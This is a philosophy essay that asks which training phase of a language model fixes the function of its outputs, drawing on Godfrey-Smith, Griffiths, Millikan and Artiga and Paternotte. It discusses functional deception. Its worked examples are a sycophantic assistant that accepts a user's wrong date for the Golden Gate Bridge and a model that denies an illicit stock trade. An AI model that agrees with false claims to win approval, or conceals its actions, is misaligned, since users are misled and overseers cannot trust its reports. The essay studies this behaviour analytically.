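# Recent selection and the function of AI outputs: which training phase decides what an output is for

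## What it means for a model's output to have a function

A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. The function of a heart is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors but is not its function. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of biology have explained this difference by how hearts came to exist. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and the noise was a side effect. According to this etiological theory of function, also called the selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier things of its kind.

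Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have comparable histories. Training adjusts a model many times, making some kinds of output more likely and others less likely. But developers train a model in phases, and two phases can favour the same output for different reasons. Anyone who uses history to determine an output's function must then decide which part of that history counts, and the decision can settle whether a misleading answer is a mistake or a deception. Philosophers have hardly begun to apply the theory to training phases. Most of the relevant work concerns organs, animal signals or the meaning of a model's internal states, and applying it to a chatbot's answers usually requires an inference.

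### Why a thing is there

In Larry Wright's formula, the simplest form of the historical idea, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with insisting on the distinction between a function and a lucky benefit, and illustrates it with fruit flies. Heat speeds up a fly's development and makes it smaller as an adult, but flies in dry places need to be big to avoid drying out. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, so the flies end up the right size. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes flies small where they need to be big. Godfrey-Smith denies that the chemistry has the function of fitting a fly's size to the climate, even where it does so, because the flies would have the same chemistry whether or not it helped them.

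Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. A small stone in a stream may stay put only because it props up a bigger one, and the current would carry it off otherwise. The small stone is there because of what it does, but propping up the bigger stone is not its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, excludes such cases by requiring the right kind of ancestry. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. A thing can also get F from the device that made it, if that device has the function of doing F and normally does F by producing things of this kind. Millikan calls this a derived proper function, and it matters a good deal for language models.

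An engineer could in principle list every cause of a model's output, down to the last multiplication. A function adds an explanation of why things of that kind exist at all, and a standard that they can fail to meet. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a mating display still has the function of attracting a mate when no mate comes. Millikan's main argument for defining functions by history is that if they depended on what a thing can currently do, a heart that cannot pump would not have the function of pumping, and so could not fail at it.

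Robert Cummins analysed another legitimate sense of "function", in which a part's function is its contribution to what some larger system can do. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, for example, though they have no purpose. Godfrey-Smith would keep both senses and never mix them. When researchers find a component inside a model that copies names from earlier in the text, and call that copying its function, they usually mean function in Cummins's sense. The question of what an output is *for* concerns function in Wright's sense.

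The historical view has an awkward consequence, which Millikan accepts. If an accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no ancestry. Likewise, two models with identical parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could have outputs with different functions if training had produced those parameters in different ways, and inspecting the finished models would not reveal the difference.

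### What each training phase rewards

Pretraining is the first and longest phase. The model receives a stretch of text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The procedure selects only for accurate prediction. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that if the most likely continuation of a text is false, the procedure does not detect the falsehood and so does not select against it.

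Instruction tuning continues training on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from answers that someone chose as worth imitating. So this phase rewards resemblance to those answers, including any conversational habits of their writers.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at pairs of responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to score new responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other.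 Both methods favour responses that people preferred or that resemble those they preferred.

In continual fine-tuning, developers repeatedly further train a model they have already trained or released, for example to add knowledge, change its tone or stop an unwanted behaviour. This phase has no characteristic reward of its own, and an update can penalise what an earlier phase encouraged.

Williams argues that these differences change what counts as success for a model. The argument builds on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past, whether through natural selection or learning from feedback. Frogs, for example, kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because such things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible black speck has failed. Now suppose that Poland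 moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. If a model with only pretraining still names Warsaw as the capital, it has succeeded on Williams's account, because that is what people would still write. The same answer would be a failure for a model that had also learned from raters who rewarded true answers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) also gives RLHF a special place in its case that a model's internal states can be about the world and not just about text.

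It is unclear, though, how far preference training selects for truth. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that feedback from human preferences will improve a model's conversational fit before it improves its "answerability", meaning the extent to which a mismatch with the facts can change what the system produces or accepts. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because raters told to reward honest answers can only reward answers that look honest. Williams's description fits when raters check the facts, but if they go by impression, that impression stabilises the model's behaviour, and a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one.

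### The disposition behind the output

Unlike a heart, a chatbot's sentence usually has no ancestors. The exact string of words may never have existed before, in which case no phase of training can have rewarded earlier copies of it. But the output disposition behind the sentence does have a training history. An output disposition is the model's standing tendency to give a certain kind of output in a certain kind of context, and training strengthens some of these tendencies and weakens others.

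Millikan's account of derived functions applies to the sentence itself. If a disposition has the function of doing F, and normally does F by producing sentences of a certain kind, then a new sentence of that kind that it produces also has the function of doing F. The sentence can fail at that function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. For example, if a disposition has the function of giving correct dates but produces a wrong one, that date fails at its function.

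A single output may not reflect what a model tends to produce, because the model scores every possible next token and the software that runs it often picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring a preference for falsehood from a false answer that was picked by chance when the scores favoured the truth. On an etiological view, such an answer is a misfire. To say what a model's outputs are for, one has to look at what it tends to produce over many runs.

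How we describe the disposition affects the verdict about its function. People who agree in conversation presumably agree, most of the time, about things that are true, so training may reward "agree with a confident speaker" almost entirely on cases in which nobody ends up with a false belief. "Agree with a confident speaker who is wrong" is a narrower tendency, and it might have a different history or no separate history. Shea's frog example suggests choosing between the descriptions by finding the property of the past cases that explains why the behaviour persisted. For a language model, that is an empirical question about training data and rewards, and usually a hard one.

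### Deception without intention

In everyday use, to deceive people is to mislead them on purpose. This standard is hard to apply to fireflies, and also to language models, since researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to models. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) gives this reason for borrowing a functional notion of deception from the study of animal behaviour. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already borrowed one, adapting a definition by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. Roughly, an AI's signal is deceptive if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the AI, the response would be appropriate if what the signal suggests were true, and what it suggests is false. The benefit can be a lower loss (the penalty for error in training) or a higher reward, and a falsehood that brings no benefit counts as an error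 rather than deception.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think that a definition of deception should not depend on who benefits, because white lies can help the listener and other lies can cost the teller something, yet all of them deceive. They instead define something as deceptive if it has the etiological function of causing misinformation and does in fact misinform. The first requirement separates deception from error. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that come. The imitation exists because it misleads. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near also misleads its neighbours. But monkeys have that call because it has carried good information often enough, so this is an error rather than deception. Subordinate capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no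 predator, which distracts dominant animals and gets the callers more food. Artiga and Paternotte list these calls as deception, even though they sound much the same, because the classification depends on why the call is there.

*Deception as Mimicry*, a later paper by Artiga and Paternotte (2023), makes the definition more exact. Something deceptive must now work by partly copying something else, as a lie resembles an honest person's true statement, and it must have the function of causing a false representation in the receiver. Maintaining a false belief counts as well as creating one, but merely preventing somebody from learning a truth does not. Other definitions are broader, as *Alignment of Language Agents* counts withholding a signal and *AI Deception* (2025) includes strategic silence.

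Some authors use "functional deception" more loosely, for any behaviour that has the effects of deception. Shkolnikov's thought experiment with coins shows why this matters. A program flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it ends up with a trade and no admission. The outcome alone looks like deceit, but it doesn't meet Artiga and Paternotte's definition, because nothing favoured the combination for its effect on anybody's beliefs.

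Under this definition, the function of a language model's output depends on which training phase we consider. During pretraining, nobody reads the model's predictions, and the loss depends on how well they match a fixed text. Effects on readers therefore cannot have helped to stabilise the model's dispositions, and it is hard to see how those dispositions could have the function of misleading readers. In preference training, people rate the outputs, and their beliefs affect the ratings they give.

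One complication is that the text that models imitate contains many lies, and some turns of phrase may have spread among people because they mislead. Millikan's idea is that speakers keep reproducing a linguistic device because of what it does between speaker and hearer, and Reynolds notes that the philosopher Grindrod has applied this idea to language models. If a model's imitation continues that chain of copies, the model might inherit the function of misleading along with the words. Shkolnikov compares a model that reproduces deceptive patterns to a person reading out a misleading script, who may well deceive the listener even though the strategy came from the script.

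### An assistant that agrees

Suppose a user writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1927 and asks for help with a photo caption. The bridge opened in 1937, and the assistant gives that date to anyone who simply asks. But this user sounds sure, and the assistant agrees with the 1927 date. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and have measured how often real assistants show it. The training history that follows is invented to keep the issues separate.

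Pretraining favoured agreement, because in written conversation people often go along with a confident statement. Preference training favoured it too, because raters liked assistants that confirmed what they had said. Later the developers noticed the problem and released an update that penalised agreement with false claims, which made the habit rarer but did not eliminate it.

If the function of agreeing is to predict text, the reply about the bridge is not functionally deceptive. The user ends up believing a false date, but causing such false beliefs is no part of why the disposition to agree exists. The capuchin's mistaken alarm is a similar case.

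If the function of agreeing is to win approval, whether the reply is deceptive depends on how it won that approval. Some raters may have known the right date and enjoyed the courteous tone anyway. They were not misled, and their ratings selected for courtesy. Other raters may have believed the date was 1927, and the assistant avoided a perhaps lower rating by agreeing with them instead of correcting them. Here, leaving a false belief in place looks like part of how agreement earned its reward. Artiga and Paternotte's account of deception covers maintaining a false belief, so the reply could be deceptive even though neither the developers nor the raters wanted anyone misled.

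A sceptic can answer that these raters already held the belief, and that training selected the reply for matching it rather than preserving it. One test is whether the raters would still have chosen the agreeable answer if they had looked up the date first. If not, its success depended on their staying misinformed. That doesn't quite show that training selected the answer for keeping them misinformed, so on this reading we can say only that the reply *may* be deceptive.

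Tests on the finished model can provide some evidence of an output's function. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report from a model in a stock-trading scenario: denying an illicit trade that took place, which protects the gains, and admitting to one that never happened, which gains nothing. If the model leans towards falsehood only when lying brings an advantage, that is some evidence that the advantage contributes to its preference. This evidence concerns what drives the model now. Etiological theorists hold that a model's history fixes the function of its outputs, so they would treat the test result as a clue to that history.

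The update makes the question harder because the most recent training worked against the habit that produced the reply. The habit may keep the function an earlier phase gave it, or it may now be a leftover, like the emu's wings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives as an example of a trait that has lost the function of flight. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths hold that recent selection fixes a trait's function, and Artiga and Paternotte adopt Godfrey-Smith's version, partly so that short-lived deceptive traits can have functions. Their definition of deception therefore comes with a view about when selection must have happened, and a critic could accept the definition but reject that view. Deciding whether the reply about the bridge was deceptive requires knowing which part of the training history determines its function.

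## The view that only recent selection counts

Godfrey-Smith holds that a trait's functions are the effects that have recently led selection to maintain it, whatever first brought it into existence. He set this out in full in 1994 as a "modern history" theory, after Griffiths took a similar position in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993). Garson's *Function and Teleology* describes the approach as perhaps the most widely accepted etiological theory. Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Griffiths was writing about language models, but if their theories apply to training, the function of a chatbot's habit would depend mainly on late training rather than on pretraining.

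### Why not the whole history?

Traits often start out doing one thing and end up doing another. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, although some biologists still think they arose for flight. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, repeats several of Godfrey-Smith's other examples. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the electric organs that some eels use to stun prey may at first only have sensed it. If the original selection determined a trait's function, our bones would be for storing phosphate. Biologists also tend to know little about what selection favoured that long ago.

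The view also helps preserve a distinction that biologists draw. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what its function is. If a trait's function is just part of its evolutionary history, the last two questions seem to merge. Godfrey-Smith separates them by time, so that an evolutionary explanation covers how a trait became established and a functional explanation covers why selection has recently maintained it. This only partly fits biologists' usage because, as Garson points out, Tinbergen meant current survival value by "function" and set the history of selection aside altogether.

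Griffiths argues for a time limit mainly because of vestiges. The human appendix once housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call it a relic of previous selection. Under a theory with no time limit, housing those bacteria would still be its function. Garson gives the example of a cave fish with only the remnant of an eye, which is not defective because it is no longer supposed to see. For a language model, the equivalent distinction is between an output that fails at its function and one that has none.

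### Godfrey-Smith's definition

Schwartz quotes the 1994 definition in full. It has five conditions. Put a little more plainly, and with a human heart as the example, a thing *m* has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. *m* belongs to a family T (hearts).
2. Members of T are components of biologically real systems of type S (animals).
3. Members of T share a property or cluster of properties C through copying (a heart's chambers and valves).
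4. One reason why members of T such as *m* exist now is that past members succeeded under selection in the recent past, by contributing to the fitness of systems of type S.
5. Selection favoured members of T because they did F, through having C.

The first and third conditions follow Millikan's ancestry requirement. The fifth separates pumping from thumping, since selection favoured hearts only for pumping. Schwartz identifies the second condition and the words "in the recent past" as Godfrey-Smith's main additions. The fourth condition requires only "one reason", so recent selection need not fully explain why hearts exist.

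### Griffiths's definition

Griffiths arrives at his definition by criticising an earlier one by the philosopher Karen Neander, who defined a trait's function as the effect that caused the underlying genes to become a larger share of the gene pool. Griffiths objects that a trait can gain a function while it becomes rarer, and uses the Hawk–Dove game from evolutionary theory to show how.

In this game, animals compete for a resource. Doves only posture, and retreat from a serious attack. Hawks fight and risk injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resource adds 2 to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 4. Two Doves average 1 each, because each gets the resource half the time. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2, and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks average −1 each, because each gains 2 half the time and loses 4 the other half. If a fraction *p* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages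 2 − 3*p* and a Dove averages 1 − *p*. Hawks average more than Doves until *p* reaches one half, so a few Hawks that enter a population of Doves will spread until they make up half of it.

Before the Hawks arrived, no rival attacked in earnest, so avoiding injury could not explain why there were Doves. Once they had, it explained why some Doves remained. Dove behaviour gained the function of reducing injury even as Doves fell from the whole population to half of it. Selection can maintain traits that are much rarer than this. In the ruff, a wading bird that Garson discusses, about 1% of males mimic females, and their unusual features still have functions.

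The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes a recent dispute over how well such cases fit a selected-effects theory. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that selection often changes direction as a trait becomes more common or rarer, and that the theory works well only in simpler and less interesting cases. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is less severe if populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium, as they do in the Hawk–Dove game.

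Griffiths's own definition concerns why a trait exists in the population at all, at whatever level. A function of the trait is an effect that a "proximal selective explanation" of its presence must include as contributing to fitness. Such an explanation appeals to selection within the last "evolutionarily significant time period", a period long enough that, given the population size and the mutation rate in the relevant genes, we would expect enough variants to arise for the trait to shrink significantly if it were useless. It can also appeal to selection that *would* have acted in that period if the mutation rate had not fallen below expectation.

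The last clause of Griffiths's definition distinguishes it from Godfrey-Smith's. Imagine a species of bird that flies every day but in which, by a fluke, no chick with worse wings has hatched for a very long time, so selection has had nothing to remove. Griffiths can still say that the wings are for flying, because selection would have removed worse wings if they had appeared at the usual rate. Godfrey-Smith's fourth condition requires actual success under selection, and there has been none recently. Schwartz calls Griffiths's definition slightly more liberal for this reason, but he objects to both definitions because many useful traits may lack the variation that selection needs.

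Griffiths also allows a trait to be a vestige relative to one function while it has another. Some primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack. Tooth-baring later came to express anger as well, and Griffiths follows Darwin in taking it to be purely expressive in humans. Human tooth-baring is therefore a vestige relative to attack, but he would not call it a vestige outright because it has not lost all its past functions. The behaviour need not have changed or become more common when its function changed. A vestige may also remain intact by luck, if the mutations that would have worn it away never arose.

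### From generations to training phases

Applied to language models, the theory suggests that an output disposition gets its function from the most recent training phase that favoured it over alternatives, and that the function is the effect for which that phase favoured it. This rule needs a time limit because selection once favoured every vestige, including the appendix, and without a limit the rule would still assign each vestige its old function.

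It also stretches the original definitions. A language model isn't a "biologically real system", and its dispositions do not form family lines as hearts do. Godfrey-Smith points out that requiring reproduction makes the concept harder to apply to inner states that an individual acquires by learning. Garson has since proposed dropping this requirement. On his theory, a disposition can gain a function if trial-and-error learning retains it over its rivals because of what it does. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and the cry then has the function of attracting him. If that is right, a model's dispositions can have functions even though they lack ancestry. Those who still require reproduction would have to find some equivalent of it in training.

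Preference training fits the idea of favouring one thing over another especially well, because people choose between outputs. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes how developers can train separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Records from these models could sometimes show why a reply was favoured, and the fifth condition of Godfrey-Smith's definition depends on that reason.

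Williams comes close to this application when he argues that preference training changes what counts as success for a model. But he concludes that fine-tuned models can develop tasks such as giving true answers, and such models could still have the task of predicting text. The recency view goes further because it implies that the older function can lapse.

### Three histories for the agreeing assistant

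One example is the assistant that accepts a user's wrong date for the Golden Gate Bridge. Pretraining made agreement common. We can assume for now that preference training came next and was the last phase.

Raters compared replies that accepted the user's claim with replies that corrected it, and they usually chose the ones that accepted it. Both philosophers would then say that the function of agreement is to win approval. With enough of this training, its older role in predicting text would become vestigial, like the role of tooth-baring in attack. Saying that agreement began as a way of continuing text would not defend the reply.

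An example from Griffiths bears on whether the reply is also deceptive. Pigeon breeders select for long tails because they wrongly believe long tails make pigeons fly faster. Natural selection can favour a trait only for something it does, so increasing speed cannot be the tail's biological function. Griffiths says the tail's biological function is to fool people into thinking it is useful, though as an artifact of the breeders it has the separate function of increasing speed. Similarly, if raters chose agreeable replies because they mistook them for accurate ones, agreement would have the function of seeming accurate, and the reply about the bridge would be functionally deceptive. But the sceptic's point about raters who already held the false belief applies here too. The breeders' mistake came before the tail, so one could say the tail is only for pleasing them.

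If the raters cared only about length and tone, and agreeable replies did no better than corrections, then nothing in preference training explains why the assistant still agrees with people. On Griffiths's definition, agreement keeps its predictive function until training has gone on long enough that we would expect an unrewarded habit to have faded. After that it is a vestige, even if by luck it has not weakened. Godfrey-Smith could say much the same but does not specify how long this takes. Either way, misleading people is not the reply's function, although it does mislead the user.

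Godfrey-Smith's and Griffiths's definitions give different results if the raters never saw a correction. Suppose the raters would have preferred agreement, and the model corrects users about one time in twenty. The developers sample 100 replies for the raters to compare, and by chance all of them agree with the user, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The raters had no correction to reject, so on Godfrey-Smith's definition preference training gave agreement no function. Griffiths counts the selection that would have happened with a more typical sample, so on his definition agreement does have the function of winning approval. If the raters would have approved because they were misled, an agreeing reply is deceptive on Griffiths's definition but a leftover on Godfrey-Smith's.

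Suppose instead that the model almost never corrects anyone. We would then expect few corrections, so Griffiths's clause about an unusually low mutation rate does not apply. But his significant period becomes longer, because it takes more training for enough corrections to appear. The period may reach back into pretraining, in which case agreement still has the function of predicting text. On Griffiths's definition, then, the less a model varies, the longer its old functions last. Godfrey-Smith's definition includes no such adjustment.

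Raters penalised agreement with false claims and preferred corrections, and such agreement fell from most conversations to one in ten. If the remaining cases exist only because training had not yet removed them, both philosophers would deny that this latest phase gave agreement any function, since it selected against agreement.

But the Hawk–Dove game shows that a trait can become rarer without losing its function. The raters may have caught the errors they could easily check and missed others. On claims that are hard to check, they could have kept preferring agreement to correction, because a correction sounds rude when the rater can't tell who is right. Agreement as a whole would then have become rarer while this narrower disposition gained a function, possibly that of leaving false beliefs in place. A steady decline in the remaining agreement when training stopped would suggest that it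 was a residue of earlier selection, whereas a stable level would suggest that something was still rewarding it.

In the original example, raters first rewarded the assistant's agreement and a later update penalised it. If only the final phase counts, agreement lost its function of winning approval as soon as the update was complete. Griffiths's version is more gradual, because he does not want functions to fluctuate with every temporary change in the environment. After a brief update, agreement would still be for winning approval and the reply might still be deceptive, but after a long enough one the same reply would be a leftover.

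### How recent is "recent"?

Much now depends on what counts as "recent", which Godfrey-Smith does not define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a complaint that backward-looking theories are untestable because they are too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. It adds that many critics do not think Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths have solved the problem. Schwartz also leaves "recently" undefined in his rival theory, on the grounds that most cases will be clear.

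Leaving "recent" vague is reasonable for the appendix, which lost its use long ago. It is harder to accept for a model that goes through several updates in quick succession, because it may be unclear which of the earlier ones count as recent. Developers know when each training phase began and ended, but the boundaries are partly a matter of labelling, so counting phases instead of time is less precise than it looks. A developer can mix example answers with preference data in one run, or divide the same training into five rounds, and it would be odd if that choice determined whether a reply was deceptive.

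Griffiths's definition handles this better because it depends on how quickly an unrewarded habit fades, which is a fact about the model and its training, whatever the phases are called. Researchers would have to estimate that rate before they could express his period in training steps. Two habits in the same model may therefore have "recent" pasts of different lengths, if one fades faster than the other. Griffiths already accepts something similar in biology, where a trait can be a vestige in one population but not in another.

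The theory is in some respects easier to test on language models than on animals. Paleontologists usually cannot recover the selection that acted on an extinct species. A developer can keep copies of a model from different points in training, along with the data and the rewards, and could repeat a phase without rewarding agreement to see what changes. Outsiders seldom have this access, which limits who can apply the theory but is not a fault in it.

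A more precise time limit would not settle how much selection is enough. *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function* (Kingsbury 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher John Matthewson that natural selection comes in degrees. Selection by raters also comes in degrees, since they might choose the agreeable reply 90 times in 100 or only 51. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict on deception has to draw a line somewhere between these rates. Every etiological theory has this problem, including those that count selection from any period.

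### Is the latest phase too short to matter?

Pretraining accounts for most of what a language model can do, so it may seem unreasonable to let a much shorter phase determine what its outputs are for. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) considers whether fine-tuning changes what these systems really do and answers "not so much", since the result is still a model of human text, only slightly skewed. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that fine-tuning isn't why language models are so impressive, and that they produce apparently meaningful text without it. The 2024 paper directs this argument at theories of what a model's states and words mean, but it could equally be an objection to the view that only recent selection counts.

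The best reply is that the explanation depends on the question. Godfrey-Smith credits Larry Wright with a relaxed view of explanation, on which an explanation cites whatever ruled out certain alternatives or made them less likely, and context determines which alternatives matter. Pretraining explains why the assistant writes English rather than gibberish, but preference training may well explain why it agrees with the user when it could have corrected him.

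In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models*, a model with only pretraining is equally likely to describe a politician called Boris Frump in highly complimentary terms or with a crude anatomical allusion. Suppose that raters dislike the crude reply and fine-tuning nearly eliminates it. Choosing between two equally likely replies takes only one bit of information, which is trivial compared with what the model learned in pretraining, but it determines which reply the user gets. A small change to the model can therefore account for the whole difference between the outputs we are trying to explain.

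Garson describes a related distinction in biology, proposed by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, between what a trait is *designed* for and what it has the *function* of doing. A trait is designed for an effect only if selection for that effect modified its structure, but it can have a function without that modification. On this proposal, agreement might have the function of winning approval even though pretraining produced nearly all the machinery behind it. David Buller considers the distinction unprincipled because it often depends on conventional decisions about where one selection pressure ends and another begins. Even so, it explains how someone can think pretraining is important and still hold that a later phase determines functions.

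The objection is stronger when the later phase did not determine which of the alternative behaviors the model ended up with. Suppose a model agreed with mistaken users 90% of the time before preference training, raters mildly preferred agreement, and the model agreed 91% of the time afterwards. If the phase was so short that agreement would have stayed near 90% without any reward, the raters' preference explains the extra percentage point but very little about why the habit exists. It would be strange to let that preference determine the function of the whole habit.

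Griffiths's time period offers a principled way to handle such a case. If preference training was too short for an unrewarded habit to have eroded, his significant period extends back into pretraining, and selection there still counts. Agreement would then have two functions, predicting text and winning approval. The latest phase displaces an earlier function altogether only if it lasted long enough that the habit would probably have faded without some new reason to keep it. So even if only recent selection counts, it does not follow that only the last phase does. A short final phase can add a function, and it can make a reply deceptive if the added function is to mislead, but it does not by itself cancel earlier functions.

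## The view that pretraining still counts

Some etiological theories set no time limit on the selection that determines function. On these theories, if pretraining ever favoured an output disposition because it helped to predict text, predicting text remains one of its functions for as long as the disposition lasts, whatever training comes later.

### Functions without a time limit

Schwartz attributes a theory of this kind to both Millikan and Karen Neander, the philosopher whose definition Griffiths set out to correct. The attribution seems fair for Millikan, whose rough definition refers only to what earlier things of the kind did "in the past", without specifying when. Griffiths complains that neither this definition nor her more formal one separates working traits from vestiges, though he adds that she hints at the distinction elsewhere and was mainly interested in language rather than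 biology.

Neander is harder to place, because Schwartz and Griffiths give opposite reports of the same article, *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Under the definition Schwartz quotes, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that helped their bearers' fitness and caused the underlying genotype to be selected. Schwartz observes that this places no restriction on when the selection happened. Griffiths quotes a version that ends differently, with the genotype's growing share of the gene pool, but also has no time limit. However, he also quotes Neander's remark that the theory "looks back to the recent evolutionary past", and reports that she distinguishes functional traits from vestiges by how recently selection favoured them. Both reports can be right, since one concerns the definition and the other her commentary on it. Buller noticed that formulations of the etiological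 theory vary even within a single author's work. Neander's definition is therefore a fair example of a theory without a time limit, though she should not be counted as defending such a theory.

Without a limit on how far back selection counts, functions accumulate. Pretraining gave the assistant's agreement the function of predicting text, and preference training may have added the function of winning approval. The later update, which penalised agreement with false claims, neither added nor removed a function. If preference training ever gave agreement the function of leaving false beliefs in place, the reply about the bridge is still functionally deceptive after the update, and more updates of the same kind would not change that.

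If pretraining still counts, a misleading answer has the function of continuing text, but that may not be its only function. Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception requires that a thing have the function of causing misinformation, and a thing with that function can have innocent ones too. So the function from pretraining doesn't rule out that the answer is deceptive.

On such a theory, a disposition can lose a function only if its line of descent is broken. Suppose an update destroyed the habit of agreeing, and later training on polite conversations built a similar habit from scratch. The new habit would not descend from the old one, so it would inherit none of its functions. If the update had only suppressed the old habit, and the habit later returned, it would have kept all its functions. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning usually destroys such habits or only suppresses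 them.

A theory that counts the whole history of selection is attractive mainly because it is less likely to deny functions to things that obviously have them. Schwartz points out that useful effects that selection has never favoured are much rarer than those it hasn't favoured lately. For language models, counting pretraining also has a practical advantage, because developers can write down exactly what pretraining rewarded but often have to guess why raters preferred one answer to another.

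### Can a small phase set the standard?

Philosophers have argued about the weight of pretraining mainly in debates about meaning, where they ask whether a model's internal states are about things like dogs and elections or only about patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, because the states are vectors, or long lists of numbers. On their account, a state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

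The first condition is not very demanding. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it through a chain of other people. Models have similar indirect links to the world because they learn from text written by people who live in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite experiments in which the geometry of a model's colour words resembles the geometry of colours. They don't think that resemblance is enough, since one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. Their account therefore also needs the second condition, which applies an etiological theory of function to a model's internals.

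The first draft of their paper, from 2023, relied mostly on RLHF. Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objected that it would be odd if such a "relatively marginal procedure" determined whether outputs have meaning. Grindrod thinks model outputs are meaningful because they belong to a language that people already use.

In the final version, which appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the objection confuses how much a phase adds to a model's performance with which standards of success it sets. Many simple organisms have internal states with meaning, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having such states. A phase that adds little to performance can still change what counts as getting something right.

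This is a good answer to the objection as Grindrod put it. If a chess club decides to count stalemate as a loss for the stalemated player, nobody plays any better or worse that evening, but some positions that used to be draws are now losses. Grindrod's premise is also dated. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

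A narrower worry remains, which is that preference training may not have acted on every internal state. A club rule applies to every game at once, whereas on an etiological theory a standard applies to an internal state only if selection acted on that state. The post argues that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success, but this is doubtful for some states. A state that encodes the date of a minor medieval battle may never have affected any answer that raters saw, in which case it would have persisted whatever they preferred. Preference training would then have set no standard for it, and any function it has would come from pretraining.

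### Two ways to acquire a standard

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two main arguments that training can give a model's states functions that involve the world. The more straightforward one appeals to training for factual accuracy, with DPO as their example. Suppose one training pair gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to what the capital of Australia is, and marks "Canberra" as better. Training makes "Canberra" more likely relative to "Sydney", and so strengthens whatever internal states favoured it. Success now depends on a fact about the world, namely which city is the capital. If a state carried this information and training kept the state for that reason, then the state has acquired the function of carrying it.

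The second argument is more tentative and concerns pretraining alone. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on records of Othello games, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The records listed only the moves, so the model never saw a board or a statement of the rules. Yet the researchers could work out from its internal states which squares were occupied and by whom. When they altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the board those states now represented.

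Training had rewarded only predicting the next move. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish a proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that concern something outside language, such as keeping track of the board. The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so states that tracked the discs improved predictions, and training kept them for that reason. The proximate and ultimate functions are compatible, just as a heart's beating is compatible with its circulating blood.

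The distinction answers a common argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent anything else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also tries to refute that argument. Grindrod rejects a version of it too, because the word representations that models learn from prediction are useful for many other tasks that involve meaning. For an etiological theorist, being useful for other tasks is not quite enough, since training must have kept the representation *because* of what it tracks. The Othello-GPT experiments come closer to establishing this by showing that the model uses its record of the board to predict moves.

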